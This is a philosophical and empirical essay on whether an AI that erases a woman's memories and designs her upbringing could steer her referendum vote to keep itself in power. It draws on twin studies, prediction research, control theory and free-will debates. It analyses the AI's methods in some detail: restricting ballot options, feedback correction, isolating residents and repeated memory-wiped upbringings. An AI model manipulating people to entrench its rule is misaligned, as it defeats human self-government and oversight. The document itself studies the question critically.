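The influence of upbringing may depend on age. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) combined repeated surveys of twins in childhood and adolescence with surveys of adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood, while the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home, and it stayed stable for the rest of adult life.

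One explanation is that people who leave home can choose surroundings that suit their inherited temperament, as *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* (2018) suggests. A cautious young man might look for cautious friends, who strengthen his caution. Mara cannot do this, because the AI chooses her companions, and she votes before she has lived anywhere else. If this is right, the settlement would keep her in something like a political adolescence, and her attitudes might change if she moved out.

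A later study by Kandler and colleagues complicates this pattern. They studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They expected genetic influence to grow with age, but found no significant difference between the age groups. For authoritarianism, the environment that only the twins shared mattered more among the adults. The two studies measured different attitudes, and the German one used only four questions to measure each, so neither study settles whether the effects of a political upbringing fade after people leave home.

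Even high heritability would not protect Mara, because a change in environment can still change a highly heritable trait. *Inheriting our politics part 1* (Hecker, 2012) gives the example of height. Developed countries have greatly reduced childhood malnutrition and disease, so most of the remaining differences in height there come from genes. The better conditions that raised the heritability of height also made people taller.

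The same could happen with opinions. Suppose that approval of the AI averages 40 out of 100 outside the settlement, with wide differences between people. Inside the settlement it averages 90, and nearly everyone falls between 85 and 95. If everybody there had the same upbringing, genes might explain most of the small differences between them, even though the upbringing had raised the average by 50 points. Twin studies cannot reveal the effect of such an upbringing, because they explain differences among people who grew up in the range of homes that exist today.

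Adoption studies offer another way to separate genes from upbringing, because adoptive parents raise children who did not inherit their genes. A study of 394 adoptive and biological families, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021), found that both genes and upbringing still influenced most of seven political attitudes after the children had turned thirty. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effects of upbringing were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. An AI might therefore find it easier to change Mara's place on the political spectrum than to make her devout.

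### Identical animals reared alike

The twin formulas leave some differences unexplained even between people with the same genes and the same home. Researchers can study these differences more closely in animals, because they can control both genes and surroundings in ways that would be unethical with children.

Freund and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, put 40 inbred mice into one large enclosure. It had five levels with tubes, nesting boxes and toys, as National Geographic describes, and radio tags recorded where each mouse went for three months. Some mice came to roam much more widely than others, and the differences grew with age. The wider roamers also tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, the brain region that surgeons removed from Henry Molaison. Differences in roaming explained 20 percent of the differences in the number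 of new neurons, according to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*

A later experiment, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023), tracked 38 mice for twelve weeks and again found growing differences between them. Some kept exploring widely, while others explored less and less. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (2018) proposes that small early differences grow because a mouse that explores slightly more has more varied experiences, which change its brain in ways that make it explore even more.

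Scientific American notes, however, that even inbred mice have tiny genetic differences, and that it is hard to tell whether the mice differed greatly in their roaming without a comparison to less closely related mice. The mice also lived together, so each had 39 companions that influenced it differently.

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) studied the Amazon molly, a fish whose daughters are natural clones of their mother. The mothers were sisters from one brood. Directly after birth, the researchers put some of the young alone in separate compartments with the same food and light and nearly the same water temperature. Starting seven weeks later, they tested each fish four times, measuring how far it swam in five minutes.

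Consistent differences between individual fish accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in swimming. Individual differences were no larger among other young fish that spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups. The variation was about as great as the researchers had seen in a related species that does not clone itself. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf reported that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish, but the corrected analysis left the main findings unchanged.

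Clonal fish differ in reproduction as well as in swimming. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed clonal fish through 152 broods with 2,522 young and found that individuals differed consistently in brood size and offspring size. Nobody has identified the cause. It might be slight differences in smell or food that build on each other, chemical changes that affect how genes work, or random events in brain growth.

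An AI that treated every resident of the settlement alike would therefore probably not produce identical people. But the biologists set the conditions and then let the fish develop, whereas the AI could watch Mara for fifteen years and respond whenever she moved away from its target, without having to predict everything that might influence her. The fish also differed in how much they swam, not in anything like a shared belief, and a restless Mara and a placid Mara might both approve of the AI.

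### A language that no adult taught

People also create things that nobody put into their upbringing. Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no common sign language. New schools in the capital, Managua, then brought deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success, while the children began signing to each other, and their signs developed into a new language.

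Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*, asked Nicaraguan signers of different ages to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. The gestures that hearing Nicaraguans made while speaking showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and the oldest signers mostly did the same. Younger signers usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Splitting an event into parts that can be recombined is a basic feature of language, and the younger signers did it far more than the older signers they had learned from.

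This is a problem for the idea that controlling what people see and hear controls what they learn. The AI chooses Mara's books and teachers, but the residents will talk to each other for fifteen years and may reach conclusions that none of the books contains. The analogy is limited, though, because children may be especially well prepared to build grammar, and there is no comparable evidence that they develop a love of self-government on their own. The inventors were also children, and the older signers generally did not take up the new way of signing. Mara is an adult, and nobody knows whether an adult without memories would learn like a child.

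### Children who use AI

AI systems now play a small part in some childhoods, as companions, tutors and toys. The evidence is mostly about how much children use them. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. About a third of the users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends, but most still spent more time with friends. In the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12 percent of American teenagers said they had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. Neither survey can show whether AI changed teenagers' values, because the teenagers were questioned only once and there was no comparison group.

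Experiments with tutors do have comparison groups, but they measure schoolwork. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower than that group when they had to work alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students with the ordinary chatbot had relied on it without learning much, which is some evidence that heavy use doesn't always have the intended lasting effect.

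AI toys come closest to the hypothetical because their users are so young. When NBC News tested several in December 2025, one made in China insisted that Taiwan is part of China. A manufacturer can evidently sell a toy that takes a political position, but NBC News did not test whether any child adopted that position or would still hold it ten years later.

No study could yet have followed such a child to adulthood. Chatbots of this kind reached the general public only in late 2022, and a child who was four then is now seven or eight. To learn about lasting values, researchers would need to compare similar children with and without the AI for years and test them again long after they stopped using it. The AI would also be only one influence alongside parents, teachers and friends, whereas Mara's AI selects all of them.

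### From real upbringings to Mara's

The studies of schooling may greatly understate what the AI could do, because no government has had such complete control. Nazi schools had to compete with families. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who thought that children like him had no chance unless their parents dared to pass on their opposition, and that few parents did. Students in China could find other views on the internet. Students in both countries also kept their memories, so they could compare official claims with what they had seen. The AI removes all three sources of resistance, and it can adapt its teaching to Mara instead of printing one textbook for millions.

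It is hard to say how much each of these matters, because real regimes rarely remove one while leaving the others. Families and neighbours may matter a great deal, since in the German results the same national schooling had about twice the effect in districts with a moderate history of anti-Semitic voting. This is also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from the low conversion rates, because a method that wins over 6 or 8 percent of people against opposition might win over far more without any.

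The same studies may overstate the AI's power because they mostly measure what people say. Voigtländer and Voth's respondents answered survey questions about Jews, but the surveys did not record how they treated anyone. In China the effect on political behaviour was too small to distinguish from zero, possibly because undergraduates had few chances to vote or organise. Cantoni and colleagues therefore used a separate survey of Chinese adults, in which people who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a protest. From this they estimate that the new books would make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to take part in disruptive politics. But the estimate assumes that trust learned from a textbook affects behaviour as much as trust adults acquired in other ways.

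There is some evidence that upbringing affects political choices as well as stated opinions. *It Runs in the Family* studied Swedish adoptees and found that influences after birth, which may include the example set by adoptive parents, had a strong effect on whether they stood for political office, a choice that takes far more commitment than stating an opinion. But this is a tendency across many adoptees, and it could not be used to predict which of them will stand.

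The AI might not need to know that about every voter. If the way it raised residents made each one 90 percent likely to vote yes, it would win the referendum easily, although about one in ten would vote no. Premise 2 could then be true enough to keep the AI in power without guaranteeing Mara's vote.

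## What it takes to steer a choice

Premise 3 is that whoever fixes a person's beliefs and values can steer that person's choices. Suppose Mara's upbringing has worked as the AI intended, and a week before the referendum she believes that the AI governs well and values order above self-government. Her vote is still uncertain. She might hear a good speech against the AI, or spoil her ballot because a clerk was rude. Whether premise 3 holds depends on how much such events affect choices and on what the AI can do about them.

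### Averages, predictions and single decisions

Shifting an average, predicting an event and securing an outcome are different abilities, and someone can have one without the others. A government that raises the tax on cigarettes can expect less smoking without knowing who will quit. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. A jailer who locks a cell can be sure the prisoner will stay there without knowing anything about his character.

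The German and Chinese schooling studies measured shifts in averages. Steering Mara means securing a particular decision from one person, which is harder, and securing the same decision from everyone in a group is harder still. Suppose controlled rearing produces the wanted choice with probability 0.95, and 20 residents choose independently. The probability that all 20 make that choice is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. An AI that needed a unanimous council of 20 would therefore fail about 64% of the time, while one that needed only a majority would almost never fail.

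The residents would probably not choose independently, because they have the same teachers and talk to each other. In the extreme case where they all vote the same way, the chance of a unanimous yes rises to 95 percent, but the AI also has a 5 percent chance of losing every vote. In a large referendum, a rumour that reaches everyone would threaten the AI more than individual quirks would.

### Planning, correcting and starting again

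One way to steer Mara is to plan everything at the start. The AI works out which upbringing will end in a yes vote, sets it up and lets it run, as the goddess Diana does with Ernie in a well-known philosophical example. The AI would have to foresee how Mara's temperament, companions and accidents will interact over fifteen years. This would probably be hard, since the clonal fish came to behave differently even in nearly identical compartments.

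Correcting along the way requires much less foresight. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and responds. If Mara befriends a sceptic in her sixth year, the AI can move the sceptic to another settlement. The AI has to keep watching, notice the change in time, and be able to reverse it. In the story, the AI does nothing on the day of the vote. If it also leaves Mara alone while she thinks the question over, it must predict what she will do over a week, which is still far easier than predicting fifteen years.

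The AI could also erase Mara's memories after each failure and try again. Let *p* be the probability that one upbringing succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This gives:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.2 of success, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. Repetition can make a weak method fairly reliable, but ten upbringings of 18 years each would take 180 years. Mara's upbringing takes only fifteen years, but she would still be eighty-six after three attempts, and the AI's chance of succeeding at least once in those three would be 49 percent.

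Mara would also have the same genes each time, along with whatever the erasure had missed, so the attempts would not be independent. Suppose each upbringing works with probability 0.4 on half of all people and never works on the other half. A first attempt on a random person still succeeds 20 percent of the time, but ten attempts succeed only about 50 percent of the time, because no number of attempts works on the resistant half. The AI could, however, improve by learning from its failures. It would also need practice ballots or some other test, since the real referendum happens only once.

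Limiting the options may take less effort than any of these methods. If Mara can vote only on whether the AI governs with or without an advisory council, the AI stays in office however she votes, and it doesn't have to erase her memories or teach her anything. But a careful observer might notice that the ballot has no option to remove the AI, and choosing between two versions of its rule would not mean that Mara approved of the AI.

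### How much the AI would have to observe

Control theory makes the difference between planning and correcting exact. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a system with possible states *x* is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A voter who is equally likely to vote yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. One who will vote yes with probability 0.95 has about 0.29 bits, and one whose vote is certain has none. Open-loop control acts without observing the system, as the AI does when it plans everything at the start. Closed-loop control, or feedback, observes the system and chooses an action accordingly. Touchette and Lloyd proved that:

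ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is how much a controller with feedback reduces the entropy, and ΔH_open is the most any controller could reduce it without observing the system. I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that the controller has gathered about the system's state. Each bit the controller learns lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty, beyond what it could have removed blindly. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds that ΔH_open must be the maximum over all starting distributions, because observing can put the controller in a situation where a blind action would work better.

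Their simplest example can be restated as a vote. Suppose a voter is equally likely to favour yes or no, and the AI can only leave her opinion alone or reverse it. If the AI doesn't know her opinion, reversing it leaves her equally likely to favour either side. If it learns her opinion, which is one bit of information, it can reverse the opinion only when she favours no, which guarantees a yes. The AI wouldn't need this information if it had an action that turned every opinion into a yes. Restricting the ballot comes close to such an action, so it requires little knowledge of Mara.

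Reducing uncertainty is necessary for control, as Touchette and Lloyd point out, but it is not enough. An electorate certain to vote no has zero entropy, just like one certain to vote yes.

Opinions also change while the AI is watching. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, showed that a controller holding a noisy system steady must take in information at least as fast as the system would gain entropy if the control stopped. They work out the case of a switch that flips by itself at an average rate γ and that the controller wants to keep in one position with probability ρ. The minimum rate of information, which comes out in units of about 1.44 bits, is:

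(2ρ − 1) × γ × ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose Mara's opinion were such a switch and, without the AI, flipped once a year on average. Keeping her at yes 95 percent of the time would require at least 3.8 bits of information a year, or about 57 bits over fifteen years, which is roughly seven typed characters. A real opinion is far more complicated than a switch, but the calculation suggests that the amount of information is unlikely to be what stops the AI. It would be harder to know which facts about Mara matter and to have an action that reliably changes her mind. The formulas assume that such actions exist, so they can rule out some kinds of control but can't show that controlling Mara is possible.

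### How well researchers can predict people

An AI needs accurate predictions whether it plans from the start or rehearses on a simulated Mara to avoid 180 years of failed attempts. Researchers have tested how well they can predict real lives, and the results are discouraging.

The largest test was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Teams received data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families covering each child from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

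The organisers scored the predictions by R², which compares their squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions / squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than with guessing the average. A simple model did almost as well as the winners with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, and nearly all the teams predicted poorly for the same families.

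Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the selected models did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (0.62) and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63). The typical gain over a single-variable model was only 0.01. These results come from half of the sample, and the researchers plan to repeat the analysis on the other half.

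For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same study to find out why their lives had been hard to predict. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

The Fragile Families Challenge and the study by Cantrell and colleagues used occasional surveys to predict outcomes years later, while the AI could watch Mara every day. The kind of data may matter too. Cantrell and colleagues cite Sivak and colleagues, who found that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large government registers, mostly because it asked people whether they intended to have children. An AI that asks Mara how she means to vote may learn more than it could from thousands of facts about her childhood.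 Cantrell and colleagues also found that measures combining several answers were somewhat easier to predict than others, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Mara's general approval of the AI may similarly be easier to predict than her vote on one ballot.

Predictions over shorter periods have been more successful. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person. The simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.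 If people repeated 80 percent of their own answers, for example, the simulations would have matched 68 percent. Newer language models may do better.

Critics dispute that Centaur explains human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing outputs cannot show whether a system thinks like a person or only produces the same answers.

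A manipulator could use accurate predictions even if they explain nothing, but the criticism matters when the AI changes the conditions. A model trained on people with ordinary childhoods has no examples of people like Mara. If it has learned which answers usually go together but not what produces them, its predictions could fail when the manipulation most depends on them. Researchers have not tested any such model on a person whose upbringing it helped to design.

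### The argument from chaos

Some limits on prediction would remain however intelligent the AI became, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson make this argument in the forum post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely lets a forecaster predict only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Weather forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson write that single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term. But they say nobody has settled how chaotic the whole brain is.

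Even a chaotic brain could produce a predictable vote. The weather three months from now is unpredictable, but July in Paris is reliably warmer than January. Nobody can forecast exactly what a Parisian will say at dinner next month, but she will almost certainly say it in French. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of some chaotic systems are predictable, but add that in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably. The argument from chaos threatens premise 3 only if predicting someone's vote is more like predicting her exact words than predicting which language she will speak.

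Several replies to the post argue that an AI could steer without predicting, just as a good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without being able to calculate its whole path. Another reply argues that chaos can help with control, because tiny causes have large effects in a chaotic system, so someone who knows its state precisely enough can control it with tiny pushes.

Touchette and Lloyd analysed a method of this kind for the logistic map, a simple equation whose values can jump around as if at random:

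xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ)

Whenever *x* comes near the target, the controller slightly adjusts *r* to keep *x* there. Suppose uncertainty about *x* doubles at each step. An observer who measures *x* once, to one part in a million, loses track of it after about 20 steps. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, a controller that measures at every step needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If its adjustments work, it can keep *x* near the target indefinitely, even where chaos would make a plan made in advance fail.

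The controller still has to stay in contact with the people it steers. One commenter suggests that if chaos in people's minds forces a manipulator to keep intervening, "a nature retreat is enough to clear their mind of the influence". According to another comment, other people who respond quickly can undo a manipulator's small pushes, even if they are much less intelligent than the manipulator. Ordinary voters can go away for a while and have friends who argue with them, but the AI has removed both protections from Mara's settlement. She could still make her vote unpredictable by tossing a coin, but few people vote that way, and the AI would still get her yes half the time.

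### Why determinism would not guarantee success

Deery and Nahmias (2023) argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that even a very knowledgeable AI could not plan Mara's vote with certainty if determinism is true, because no information travels faster than light. They imagine someone who sets up 5,000 dominoes to fall over 500 seconds and switch on a "Happy New Year" sign. As the first domino falls, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation reaches the earth just in time to disable the switch. Nobody on earth could have known about the flare when the dominoes began to fall.

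A planner who wants to guarantee a decision thirty years ahead would need to know about everything that could affect it by then, including events up to thirty light-years away. Deery and Nahmias give the example of a message from an alien civilisation that arrives just before a man is due to steal a wallet. He stays at home to watch the news and never finds the wallet. For Mara's fifteen years, the AI would need to know what is happening now up to fifteen light-years away, and no signal from those events could have reached it yet.

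The argument rules out a guarantee of success, but it may hardly change the odds. People are unlikely to change their votes because of a message from aliens, and Deery and Nahmias acknowledge that the earth is a relatively closed system in which people can make some short-term predictions with confidence. They also argue that tiny differences can grow in brains and societies, so longer plans are more likely to fail. Their argument does not exclude a manipulator who keeps watching and intervenes when something goes wrong. For example, the AI could postpone the referendum in response to the aliens' message.

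Even in a deterministic world, the AI also could not safely announce its forecasts. If Mara learned that the AI expected her to vote yes, she might vote no to prove it wrong. The AI would have to keep its forecast secret or find one that would still be correct after she heard it, which would be impossible if she always did the opposite of what it predicted.

So even in a deterministic world, someone who fixed Mara's beliefs and values and then stopped intervening could not be sure how she would vote. Premise 3 is more plausible if the AI also controls what happens to her between the end of her upbringing and the vote.

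### Steering a choice that nothing determines

If libertarians about free will are right, Mara's vote may be undetermined. The AI could then know everything about her up to the moment of choice and still only be able to estimate how likely she is to vote each way.

A manipulator may still get what it wants by controlling which choices remain possible. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) adapts an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele about a kind woman named Paru, who dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators replace her values overnight with those of a killer. The next day, she can decide to kill Peter, decide to kill Pecker, or fall unconscious. Nothing determines which of these will happen, and she decides to kill Peter. The manipulators could not have ensured that she would choose Peter, but they had ensured that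 she would not consciously decide to spare both twins. The ballot that offers two versions of AI rule similarly restricts what Mara can choose, although it leaves her values unchanged.

The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina proposed a way for God to have much finer control over undetermined choices. According to his *Concordia* (1588), God knows what every possible person would freely do in any circumstances. For example, he might know that Mara would freely vote yes if she had these fifteen years and faced this ballot. God knows this before deciding what to create, so he can plan history by choosing which people to create and which circumstances to put them in. Molina called this "middle knowledge" because it lies between God's knowledge of necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, and his knowledge of what will actually happen in the world he decides to create.

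Molina's God controls free choices by selecting the circumstances people face. He does not choose what people would freely do in those circumstances, so their own dispositions limit what he can achieve. If Mara would freely vote no in every situation that left her free, God could force her to vote yes or decide not to create her, but he could not get her to vote yes freely.

Thomas Flint defends this view in *Divine Providence* (1998) as a way to reconcile God's governance of everything that happens with people's libertarian freedom. God plans around Mara's choice, but she makes it, and she could have chosen otherwise in the same circumstances. If she had been going to choose otherwise, God would have known that and could have planned differently.

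In *On the Nature and Existence of God* (1991), Richard Gale objects that such control would cancel freedom. If one man deliberately arranged another's psychological make-up and so brought about most of his behaviour, we would not call the second man free. Gale thinks Molina's God has this kind of power over everyone. A follower of Molina can answer that Mara's make-up and circumstances do not cause her vote, since she could still refuse. That reply is convincing if freedom requires only that nothing before the choice determines it, but much less so if freedom also requires that nobody else selected the choice in advance.

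It is also hard to see what could make statements about undetermined choices true. Suppose Mara never faces the referendum, and her character would have left both votes open. No fact about the world seems to make it true that she would have voted yes rather than no. Molina's defenders reply that statements about future free choices raise the same puzzle. Nothing that exists today settles those statements either, yet many people think they are already true or false.

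An AI would not have middle knowledge even if God does. It could learn only from what people actually do. From that it might learn that 95 percent of people like Mara vote yes, but not which way her own undetermined vote would go. Raising her again would not reveal this either, because an upbringing that ended in a yes could, if repeated exactly, end in a no. If steering requires certainty, premise 3 is therefore false for undetermined votes. If high reliability is enough, the premise could still be true, provided the AI can make a no very unlikely.

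## Whether the steered choices would be free

Premise 4 is that steered choices can look free. It is harder to say whether Mara's vote really would be free, and philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades.

In a passage that McKenna quotes in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, the philosopher Robert Kane distinguishes two ways of getting people to do what one wants. Constraining control forces them to act against their will, as a robber does with a gun. Covert non-constraining control, which is the AI's method, shapes what they want, so that they do as the controller wishes and feel that they have made up their own minds.

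One of Kane's examples is the planned community in Skinner's *Walden Two*. Its founder, Frazier, says the residents are able to do anything they wish, but their conditioning from an early age ensures that they never wish for anything out of reach. There is no coercion or punishment, and Frazier calls the community "the freest place on earth". The residents endorse their desires when they reflect on them, which is Harry Frankfurt's test for free will. Kane thinks they still lack free will in a deeper sense, because other people created their purposes.

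Most cases in this debate concern whether a killer is morally responsible. Philosophers who discuss them usually understand free will as the control people need to deserve praise or blame, so judging whether the killer is responsible also means judging whether the killer acted freely. This understanding of free will applies to voting too, since someone who knowingly keeps a plunderer in office may deserve blame.

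### Sally, Ernie and Professor Plum

Alfred Mele imagines a man named Chuck who enjoys killing people. When Chuck was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had some reservations about it. He freely set out to overcome them and succeeded. One day he stalks and kills a homeless man named Don.

Mele also invented Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on earth, whose values rule out even a desire to seriously harm anyone. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases those values and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The psychologists have left her memory intact, so the desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason to hold back if she can get away with it, and she kills George that afternoon.

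De Marco and Cyr note that many people judge that Chuck is responsible for killing Don but that Sally is not responsible for killing George. Yet Chuck and Sally have similar values and may reason equally well when they kill. Sally has undergone mid-life manipulation, which changes the values of someone whose character is already formed. If the common judgement is right, a person's freedom depends on both what her values are and how she acquired them.

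Sally's surprise is a clue that something has happened to her, but Mara has no such clue because she cannot compare her present values with her old ones. She would still know that her memories begin at age forty-one, so the AI would have to give her some explanation, such as an illness.

In a second kind of case, original design, someone arranges a person's origin or starting conditions so that a planned choice follows later. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2011) quotes Mele's best-known example, in which the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the state and laws of her deterministic universe to work out how to build a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man who brings the event about. Thirty years later that man, Ernie, is mentally healthy, well informed and exceptionally self-controlled, and he has never had a different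 set of values for anyone to replace. He thinks carefully, judges that the act that will bring about the event is best, and does it.

Mele then asks how Diana could affect Ernie's freedom. In another deterministic universe, the same zygote might form in the ordinary way and grow into a man who does exactly what Ernie does. The man has no say in either universe over what produced the zygote, the rest of the world at that time, or the laws of nature.

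The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses four cases to link brain control to ordinary life. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He meets the main conditions compatibilists have proposed: he acts in character, endorses his desires, responds sensibly to reasons, and can regulate his behaviour by moral considerations.

In Case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly. In Pereboom's 2001 version, they produce his every mental state from moment to moment. In a more recent version, they press a button just before he starts to reason, which makes him reason selfishly enough to decide to kill. In Case 2, neuroscientists create Plum and program him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they cannot control him afterwards. In Case 3, his home and community rigorously train him to be just as selfish, when he is too young to prevent or alter the training. In Case 4, he has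 an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Mara's story combines mid-life manipulation with original design. The AI erases the memories of a woman who already has a character, then arranges the conditions in which she will develop a new one, having already chosen the vote it wants from her. Plum's Case 3 is the closest match, because his character also comes from years of training by other people. But Plum never had an earlier character that would have objected to the training, and his community need not have had any particular killing in mind.

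### The manipulation argument

Incompatibilists use these cases to argue that determinism would leave nobody free:

- The manipulated person does not act freely and is not responsible for the act.
- No relevant difference separates the manipulated person from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
- So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not free or responsible either, and compatibilism is false.

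Pereboom defends the claim of no difference by comparing each case with the next. He argues that if Plum is not responsible in Case 1, the time lag in Case 2 cannot make him responsible, and neither can the more familiar causes in Case 3 or the ordinary upbringing in Case 4. He thinks the best explanation for why Plum is not responsible in any of these cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

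A compatibilist has to reject either the claim about the victim or the claim of no difference. Some insist that the victim may be responsible, which is called a hard-line reply because it goes against most people's first reaction. Others accept that the victim is not responsible but find a difference between the victim and everyone else, which is called a soft-line reply.

### Replies that the victim may be responsible

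Frankfurt took the hard line, holding that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for the choices it leads to. He pointed out that everyone's character comes from "circumstances over which we have no control", and he thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's designs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares responsibility on this view to weight, which a person has at a given moment regardless of how she came to have it. Those who disagree think responsibility depends on how it came about, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, whatever it looks like.

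The philosopher Gary Watson used a real murderer, Robert Harris, to show how strongly a person's history can influence judgements of blame. Harris killed two boys with extraordinary callousness, after a life that had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty, youth detention and prison. Watson thought that knowing this history gives people reason to feel ambivalent about blaming Harris, though he did not claim that it had left Harris unable to act responsibly. A defender of Frankfurt can explain this ambivalence only by showing that the abuse left Harris with an impairment that he still had when he killed.

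McKenna defends a more cautious hard line by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum is as complex as anyone else, and can feel remorse, pride, gratitude and resentment. Someone open-minded about determinism should therefore say that he might be responsible. If there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, they should say the same about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1. McKenna concludes that it is not clear that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. This doesn't prove that Plum is responsible, but it would be enough to stop the manipulation argument.

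Pereboom answers that people with open minds should also be willing to learn from clearer cases. Someone unsure about Case 4 might see that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and change her mind about Case 4. McKenna accepts that Case 1 is some evidence for incompatibilism, but he offers real lives as counterevidence. His example is Ann, whose parent died slowly during her childhood while receiving an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. The experience taught her that life should not be squandered, and she sees it as a source of her freedom. Most people would still hold Ann responsible for her actions, although she did not choose what shaped her. Pereboom acknowledges that this reaction counts against his position.

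Ann's case only weakly supports the claim that Mara is free. As McKenna himself notes, nobody made the parent ill in order to shape Ann's values, whereas the AI designed the settlement to shape Mara's. Ann also knows what shaped her and is glad of it. Mara might feel differently about her teachers if she learned why the AI had chosen them.

Other philosophers try to explain why the hard line sounds so implausible. John Martin Fischer suggests that people correctly notice that the victim has lost autonomy but wrongly conclude that she has lost responsibility. Some suspect that people blame the manipulators so strongly that they excuse the victim. Natalie's case tests this idea. She is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values overnight, and the next day she deliberates and kills her neighbour. If Natalie also seems not responsible, the reason cannot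 be that people blame a manipulator, because there is no manipulator.

A compatibilist can also concede that manipulation reduces a person's responsibility. In earlier work, McKenna argued that victims of mid-life manipulation are as responsible as anyone for what they then do, but are responsible for fewer things, because they did not help form the character they act from. On this view, Chuck is responsible for his cruelty as well as for killing Don, while Sally is responsible only for killing George. Cyr goes further, arguing that compatibilists must treat some of these victims as less responsible for the act itself.

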